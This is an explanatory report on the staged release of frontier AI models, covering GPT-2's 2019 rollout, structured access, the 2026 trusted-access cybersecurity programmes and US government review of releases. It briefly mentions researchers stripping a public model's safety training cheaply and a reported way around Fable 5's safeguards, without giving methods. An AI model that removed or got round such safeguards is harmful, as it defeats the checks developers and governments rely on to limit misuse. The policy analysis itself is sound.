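# Staged release of frontier AI systems to trusted pilot users

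## What a staged release is and how it became usual

A staged release makes an AI model available in steps, each to more people or with fewer limits than the last. Developers use it mostly for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. A company might give a new model to a few dozen organisations and study how they use it before selling it to everyone. Those organisations are its pilot users, a term that also covers anyone who has a version that others cannot get. General availability, which some models never reach, begins when any paying customer or member of the public can use the model.

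The practice dates from 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, published a text generator called GPT-2 in four instalments over nine months. AI researchers then normally shared their trained models freely, and many academics objected to the delay. By 2026, developers commonly restricted the first stage of release for their strongest models.

### What a developer can stage

The size of the user group is the most visible part of a staged release that a developer can vary. The developer may also vet applicants before admitting them, by checking who they are, what they do and how good their security is.

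A developer can also unlock capabilities separately. This matters most for dual-use capabilities, which can be used to protect or to harm. For example, the ability to find flaws in a web browser helps engineers fix them and criminals exploit them.

A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model. A hosted model may run behind a safeguard classifier, an automated filter that detects risky requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. The developer can loosen that filter for a bank's security team while keeping it strict for the public.

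A developer that widens access too early can reverse the step if the model is hosted, but not if people have already downloaded its weights (the numbers that a model has learned in training). A hosted model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests, while downloadable weights let users run their own copy. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that after release a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. A developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for less than $200 of computing.

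A limited preview is a temporary stage in which only selected users have the model. It leads up to a release gate, where the developer weighs evidence and decides whether to widen access. A trusted access programme is a standing scheme that gives vetted users capabilities blocked for everyone else, often through several access tiers with different permitted uses and conditions. The programme may continue for months after the public gets the same model, because the developer does not expect the blocked capabilities to become safe for general use just because time has passed.

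Developers stage releases for two reasons, which they often combine. One is to learn from real use, since outsiders try things that the developer's testers did not think of. The other is to give defenders a head start over attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain critical software through *Project Glasswing*, so that they could find and repair flaws early. It also promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, so the project served both purposes.

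The two purposes call for different pilots. A pilot meant for learning ideally has users who resemble the eventual public, including careless ones, and the developer needs to see what they do. A pilot meant to provide a head start ideally goes to the owners of software that attackers would target, and its success is measured by how much they repair before others obtain a similar model. Zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers, makes a learning pilot much less useful but has little effect on a head start.

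Pilot users may also influence later users, whether or not the developer intends it. They can pass on norms, which are a group's shared expectations about how to do something properly, and overtrust, which is the habit of relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) and could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), saying it feared the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version, with the code for generating text from it, and withheld the training data, the training code and the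 full model's weights. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion.

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May and adopted the term "staged release" for releasing successively larger versions. OpenAI's early and later posts give slightly different parameter counts for the same models, so this report includes both.

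| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model made public | Earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The date of the last step comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

Between releases, OpenAI gave outside partners the larger models under a legal agreement. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software can still recognise GPT-2's text after the model is trained further on a specialised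 subject.

The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so the result depended on human judgment as well as the model's writing. A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

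Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury team showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had said in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to work. OpenAI released the model anyway. In May it had named the factors it was weighing, including ease of use, demand for good purposes and the likelihood of replication, but it had set no threshold for any of them, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the findings alone.

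Other groups' work had also weakened the case for waiting. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November others had publicly released larger language models. OpenAI said it finished its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The case for waiting had lasted until August partly because Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged approaches.

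In a technical report published with the August release, OpenAI said it expected staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, to become a key foundation of responsible publication. In November it added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of strong evidence only weakly supports staging itself, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest spammers. OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more coherent.

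*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, treated the staged release of GPT-2 as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also identified a conflict of interest in the usual arrangement, where an outside auditor depends on the developer for early access and may fear losing it after sharing unflattering results. The survey proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

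According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, much of the academic reaction held that the model was nothing special and that secrecy served only to generate media hype. Howard was undecided. He estimated that an outsider could rebuild the model for roughly $100,000, which meant a delay of a couple of months. He valued that delay and wanted AI to have a custom like the one in computer security, where researchers warn defenders before publishing a flaw. But he also thought that the most likely serious abuser was a foreign state running disinformation campaigns, which could easily pay $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

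Nothing in the public record settles whether OpenAI was seeking publicity. Howard's objection is stronger because it applies even if OpenAI's motives were good. A delay protects people only if those who need to prepare can use the time, and in 2019 most of them had only the smaller models to prepare with.

### Structured access and the release gradient

Publishing a model's files in instalments is a crude way to control what people do with them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, attributed this to a model being both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who controls only the information must give users either too little to run the model or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers worried that the replies of a chatbot called DialoGPT were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text,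 but a determined user could find substitutes for that code online. Holding back the larger sizes of GPT-2 had a similar flaw, since a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Shevlane classed GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" for this reason.

Structured access, his alternative, lets people use a system without giving them the information behind it. It needs two sorts of control, both far easier to apply when the developer hosts the system. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data, or could vet applicants and reject those who plan to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape those limits.

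Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could watch for violations, block users and change the rules later. Shevlane noted that OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the arrangement.

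He took seriously the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He replied that open release does not distribute the power to set common rules, because each user can use the model as they like but has no say over how others use it. Sharing that power would require governments or independent bodies to set standards for access. The argument is sound but incomplete, since it leaves the developer in charge as long as no such body exists.

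In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of openness: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and all other components published. A more open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. Hosted and downloadable models can each be either public or gated, meaning restricted to selected people. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. Either caution or commercial interest could explain that pattern.

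Staged release is a slightly odd fit as one of the six levels, because in practice it often means moving from one level to another. OpenAI first offered DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, as a hosted service, and opened an API seven months later. It used waiting lists for both GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 to admit people in batches. Stability AI similarly planned to offer hosted access to its picture generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

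Hosting models also let developers borrow the canary release from software engineering. In a canary release, engineers send a new version to a small share of users, compare its error rate with that of the old version, and withdraw it if it does worse. The method depends on the small group resembling the large one and on failures showing up quickly in the records. A pilot with vetted users can catch crashes and bad answers in much the same way, but it is a poorer test for malicious use because the developer picked users it thought unlikely to attempt any.

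### The releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a hosted model for a restricted group. Despite its name, the company had no plans to make this model generally available. It wanted to offer models of the same class at scale eventually, and planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming, less dangerous Claude Opus model. In such a plan, the stages run across several models, and the developer refines safeguards on one model before relying on them for another.

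In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he sided with the caution. Critics in 2019 had also suspected a bid for publicity, but Willison had more evidence to go on. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Willison also checked Anthropic's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system. He found a March 2026 fix in the public code, surrounded by lines about 27 years old.

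OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 followed later in 2026, and each of them also went to a restricted group first.

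## How developers choose the first users

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each ran a restricted cybersecurity programme in 2026, but they chose participants differently. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations whose software it considered critical. Google announced its programme with more than 650 partners, many of them governments, infrastructure operators or customers of its cloud business. OpenAI let individual security researchers apply alongside companies. These choices determine who gets protected first and limit what a developer can learn from a pilot.

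### Who can get in

Anthropic named eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing in April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors.

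Anthropic chose the second group of partners by how much harm an attacker could do through their code (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, though it did not explain how it made the estimate. Because the criterion includes everyone who depends on the code, a small vendor whose software runs inside thousands of other companies can rank above a large retailer. Many of the new partners were vendors of this kind, including some non-profits.

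The June announcement described no application procedure, and organisations that wanted to join had to approach Anthropic. Within ten days of the launch, the Indian financial technology firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs were asking for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic also runs a trusted access programme that anyone on a paid plan can apply to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which have included the Mythos models since October. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The other two, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are for organisations. Anthropic moved Glasswing's existing members into Specialized Access without asking them to reapply.

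Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, listed three groups that would get access first:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- technology platforms whose software many others build on

Applicants go through the team that manages their Google Cloud account, and Google directs non-customers to instructions for becoming customers. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is a specialised model that Google describes as much cheaper to run than a traditional frontier model. This may partly explain why Google could start with so many partners.

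OpenAI's programme is open to the widest range of applicants. It began in February as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. By April, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). But at first it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individual adults can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red.

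### What the developers check

A thief who breaks into a pilot user's network may get the restricted model along with everything else, so developers check an applicant's own security. Each new Glasswing partner had to meet Anthropic's requirements before receiving the model. The company's June announcement did not list them, but the rules for Specialized Access, which Glasswing members later joined, give an idea of the level. An organisation must attest that it does the following:

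- uses login methods that resist phishing, with a single sign-on system
- replaces the keys that let its programs reach the model at least every seven days
- restricts outgoing network traffic
- carries out background checks
- lets staff use the model only from company accounts and from managed devices with malware protection

Defense Access is easier to qualify for. Until 15 December 2026, it requires only some form of multi-factor login and weekly key replacement.

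For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, so its members need access to the abilities that the safeguards normally block. The evidence Anthropic wants depends on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | What it must supply |
|---|---|
| Company with its own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid scheme for reporting bugs that has run for a year; the team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test; and certified staff, published work or a redacted test report |
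| Security testing firm | One of: authority to assign official identifiers to flaws, full membership of the incident-response association FIRST, recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | A business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference |
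| Government red team | The team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone approves each test; and certified staff, published work or a redacted test report |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm elsewhere, such as in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The row for smaller firms matters for fairness because it lets competent newcomers qualify without an established reputation.

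Google looks more at past conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* states that the company runs background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical operations. *Fairwind Program* does not define an ethical record, so applicants cannot easily predict the outcome. Once admitted, an organisation may give access to the model only to its internal security, incident response and penetration testing staff.

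### What an identity check establishes

Persona, an identity verification company, checks individuals who apply to OpenAI. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process includes a government identity document, the "know your customer" checks used in banking, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. A successful check links the account to a real person, so OpenAI knows whom to exclude after abuse, and that person cannot easily return under another name.

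OpenAI separately requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. The identity check shows who opened the account, and the key makes it harder for someone else to take it over later. A verified member can still share the results with a friend.

Neither check reveals what a person intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request could come from an engineer repairing a product or from a criminal who has copied someone else's code. A passport doesn't show who owns the code, whether the owner has agreed to the test, or whether the applicant is skilled in security work.

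Companies face a different check, which relies heavily on what they say about themselves. An applicant describes the organisation, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use, and promises that the information is true. The person who submits the form then shows identification and gives basic company details. OpenAI's attached terms make a false answer a serious breach of contract and require the customer to cover claims from third parties if someone misuses its access. Those terms should deter a bank with assets and a reputation to protect, but they would do much less to deter a shell company set up to obtain the model. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

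The checks can also go wrong. When OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, it removed some individual members' access. It apologised and invited them to apply again under the current rules, but did not promise to readmit them. Applicants who fail verification may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff can neither override the result nor explain the checks behind it, so a legitimate researcher can be shut out without learning why. OpenAI also does not offer the programme in every region, so even a trustworthy applicant can be excluded because of where they live.

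### Who makes the decision

Anthropic decides whom to admit to all three programmes, although it reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It aims to answer Defense Access applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target response time for Specialized Access.

OpenAI has been the most critical of developers choosing who gets access. In April it argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it would use clear, objective criteria that it could automate over time. Identity checks fit that description, but OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use, the risks, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Because an identity check can't establish that ability, OpenAI still has to use judgment,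 especially for the more powerful tier.

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) was more open about the judgment involved, listing reasons why an organisation might not get access, such as a main business outside defensive work or an identity that Anthropic could not confirm. Anthropic also considers whether the laws of the applicant's country could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious if the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The concern about local law is reasonable, since a government might compel even an honest company, but it means a firm can be at a disadvantage because of where it operates, whatever its conduct.

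### How selection affects what a pilot can teach

Developers in these programmes select users for their systemic importance, competence, accountability and existing commercial ties. Each criterion makes the first users differ from later ones in skill, motive or task, and so affects which lessons from the pilot apply to wider release.

Glasswing chooses its first users mainly for their systemic importance. This works better for giving those users a head start than for learning about ordinary use. A company that maintains software for 100 million people generally has security engineers, a process for testing repairs and strong reasons to be careful. Developers can learn from it how many flaws a model finds in a large, mature codebase, but not what happens when a clinic with no security staff gets a list of 300 suspected flaws.

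A pilot whose users are chosen for competence will understate how much typical users overtrust the model. An expert can often recognise when a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, while a beginner might accept the report and "repair" working code. Experts also get more out of a model, so the pilot may overstate what a typical user or criminal could do with it. Red teams are about the best pilot users available for estimating what a skilled attacker could do, since they do nearly the same work with permission.

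Red teams are also useful for finding safeguards that are too strict, because much of their legitimate work looks like an attack. They are less useful for finding safeguards that are too weak, because testers with approved access usually have little reason to disguise the purpose of a request the way a criminal would.

Someone who has shown a passport or signed a contract with penalties has more to lose than an anonymous customer, and so has less reason to misuse a model. If such a group rarely misuses a model, that may be because the model is safe, because the checks kept bad actors out, or because members behaved knowing that OpenAI or Anthropic could identify them. Only the first explanation would still apply if the developer offered the same capabilities to the public without those checks.

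Commercial ties are harder to identify as a reason for selection because they overlap with the other reasons. Google recruits Fairwind partners through its cloud sales accounts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing at its launch and also offer Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Anthropic had good reason to include all three regardless of these ties, since they maintain software that billions of people use. Public information does not show how much the business relationship influenced its choice. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

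Existing customers make convenient pilot users because they already have accounts, contracts and trained staff. For the same reason, they run into fewer of the problems a newcomer would have. They may also soften their criticism to protect their relationship with the developer. The 2021 survey of foundation models raised the same concern about auditors.

These differences matter most when a developer generalises from the pilot. In June, Anthropic wrote that the millions of organisations and developers exposed to attack could and should copy how its partners had adapted to the new tools. The partners had used the model at large scale, exchanged advice with one another and worked with outside specialists to sort the findings. Most small organisations have no such network and could not pay for those specialists. Some of the partners' habits will transfer, but Glasswing alone cannot show which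 ones, because it included few organisations like those that would have to copy them.

OpenAI's lower tier resembles the eventual public more closely because it includes thousands of individuals, but they all wanted security capabilities enough to go through a check. A developer could partly correct for this selection by studying ordinary users with the full safeguards on and comparing their mistakes with those of the experts.

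### Whether early access favours large American firms

The first Glasswing group supports the complaint that early access goes to large American organisations. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic drew its initial participants from the United States and Britain. None were Indian companies, according to The Mainstream's *India seeks early access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI to strengthen cyber defence*, even though India has one of the world's largest software industries.

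Nasscom, the trade body for India's IT industry, asked to join the pilot. According to The Tech Portal, it wrote to Anthropic arguing that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. This is a better argument than a general appeal to fairness because it uses Anthropic's own criterion. If harm to the people who depend on the code is what counts, the maintainer's nationality should not matter. Anthropic could answer that an American bank can scan the code it owns and pass on the results. But the bank would need the staff to do this, and many companies hire Indian firms because they lack that staff.

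Nasscom and India's IT ministry met Anthropic a few weeks before the June expansion, which included India, according to Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost*. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* also names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. India is the only one that is not a high-income country. The newly admitted companies reportedly included Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix, and two institutions central to international finance, Euroclear and SWIFT. The expansion therefore did more to address the objection about American firms than the one about large firms.

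How much access India obtained is unclear. The Indian Express, citing an unnamed official, reported on 7 June that four government bodies were understood to have the model, including CERT-In, the national agency that responds to computer attacks. The country's largest IT services firms were still in talks. Sources in Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* put the number of Indian members in single digits.

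Yet on 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said India was still talking to its American counterparts about joining Glasswing (Prokerala, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity testing*, 2026). *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that access was still under negotiation ten days later, with US export restrictions the main obstacle. Krishnan spoke on the record, so his account deserves more weight than the June reports, though a few bodies may have had access that he was not counting.

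Krishnan also said that India could do about 60–70% of the planned security testing with models it already had, so exclusion from Glasswing did not leave the country defenceless. But the remaining tests may well include those for flaws that only a stronger model can find.

Organisations admitted late get less of a head start, even if everyone eventually gets in. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which implies a total head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from April. An organisation that joined in June had missed about two of those months. Data Ingenious, an email software company in Jaipur, announced on 21 November that it had access to Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model that Anthropic gives only to organisations in its Cyber Verification Program. By then, more than half of the head start had passed, even on the longer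 estimate. The announcement is at least some evidence that firms outside the original group can get access through open applications, though it did not name the company's tier or describe any results.

Volunteers write much of the free software that large companies depend on. Their code can easily meet a test of systemic importance, but small open-source maintainers lack the money and staff to use a frontier model. The Linux Foundation represented some of this community from the start of Glasswing, but in June Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical open-source software among the groups it would prioritise next. They can now apply individually for Defense Access, which the original Glasswing did not offer.

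Developers have also offered money. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and other participants, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it announced a further $35 million fund in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), for organisations that help maintainers patch flaws, automate the work or redesign software to resist whole classes of attack. In February OpenAI promised $10 million in credits to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. It now invites infrastructure operators, non-profits and open-source maintainers to register for subsidised access through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but doesn't guarantee that they will qualify.

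Credits pay for a model to search code, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and repairing the flaws that models find. A volunteer with a full-time job may be worse off after receiving a thousand new reports without more time to handle them. Cash can pay for that time, but the $4 million in donations was only 4% of the sum that Anthropic set aside for credits. The August fund is aimed more directly at repairs, but it also pays in credits and is starting with a small number of large grants.

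OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) objects to narrow access altogether, arguing that criminals can already do real harm with mid-level models, so confining the best ones to a few partners leaves most defenders exposed. Anthropic counters that nobody has yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. Both companies may be right, because the case for widening access depends on whether the next group of users would help defence more than it would raise the risk of a leak. That is likely for a water utility's main software supplier, and much less likely for an applicant whom nobody can identify.

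The most practical compromise is to give small organisations a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive findings and suggested repairs. Security companies are also building the model into their products. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security contractors and sector organisations. This approach could protect many people who would never pass the vetting required of a red team and don't need to. It does less to correct the bias in what developers learn, because people who receive a finished repair never show the developer how they would have used the model themselves.

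## How the US government came to influence who goes first

Until June 2026, American developers largely decided which outsiders would use a new model first. That month, President Trump invited developers to submit their strongest models for review, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models already in use, and White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back a new one. Only the Commerce Department's restriction was legally binding, but each step gave officials some influence over who could use a model and when.

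### The executive order of 2 June

Federal testers already had early access to some models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

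Trump went further on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, which also deals with who receives a model early. The White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

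The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that determination. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

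- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select those partners

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which normally precedes public release. Several news reports instead described them as a period before public release. A developer that used the whole framework would therefore give its model first to the government, then to partners it had selected with officials, and then to the public.

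Agencies cannot treat Trump's order as authority to require a licence or permit for releasing a model. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that this limit does not address export controls, and considered covered models strong candidates for them. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on the framework. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent agency, and the order does not mention CAISI. A source told Axios that CAISI had been instructed to take down the announcement of its new testing agreements while the White House worked out the order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

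### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers that described a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

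The requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for an end to the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

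Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau at the Commerce Department administers export controls, later defended the decision, and S&P Global quoted him as saying that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's function. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original safeguards and an improved set, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since officials may consider a safeguard strong and still find the remaining risk too high. But Kessler's answer does not explain how they reached that judgment.

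On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Tech Policy Press reported that the permission covered a list of specific entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

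The permission followed meetings between Lutnick and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what the government had required of Anthropic. Anthropic later said that it had trained an improved safeguard classifier while working closely with officials, and that the new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

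Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. It also said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

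### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while the Anthropic restrictions were in force. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked for this. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. Reuters, citing the same report, said the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

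OpenAI was less direct in public. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, it wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, reported that there were 20 partners and that the government had approved their names. Approval would give the government the power to exclude partners, which merely receiving a list would not. Altman's memo supports the report of government approval, but it is unclear whether officials turned any customer down.

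OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, security teams and partners abroad. It agreed to a temporary version because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. CAISI carried out the government's evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The broad release followed on 9 July.

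The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's models offline, which gave OpenAI reason to agree to the request. But fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

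Quartz judged that the preview went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. The preview did resemble the order's plan for selecting partners jointly, but the agencies had not yet finished the framework, so no agreed rules limited what officials could ask for.

### What was voluntary and what was ordered

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | The president's general authority over agencies |
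| 12 June | Licence requirement for foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic | Export control law |
| 26 June | Permission to give Mythos 5 to listed partners | Exemption from the licence requirement | Export control law |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Government request that OpenAI accepted | No legal order announced |
| 4 August | Presentation of the review framework to companies | Voluntary | Executive Order 14409 |

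The 12 June directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company privately that it needs an export licence. Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

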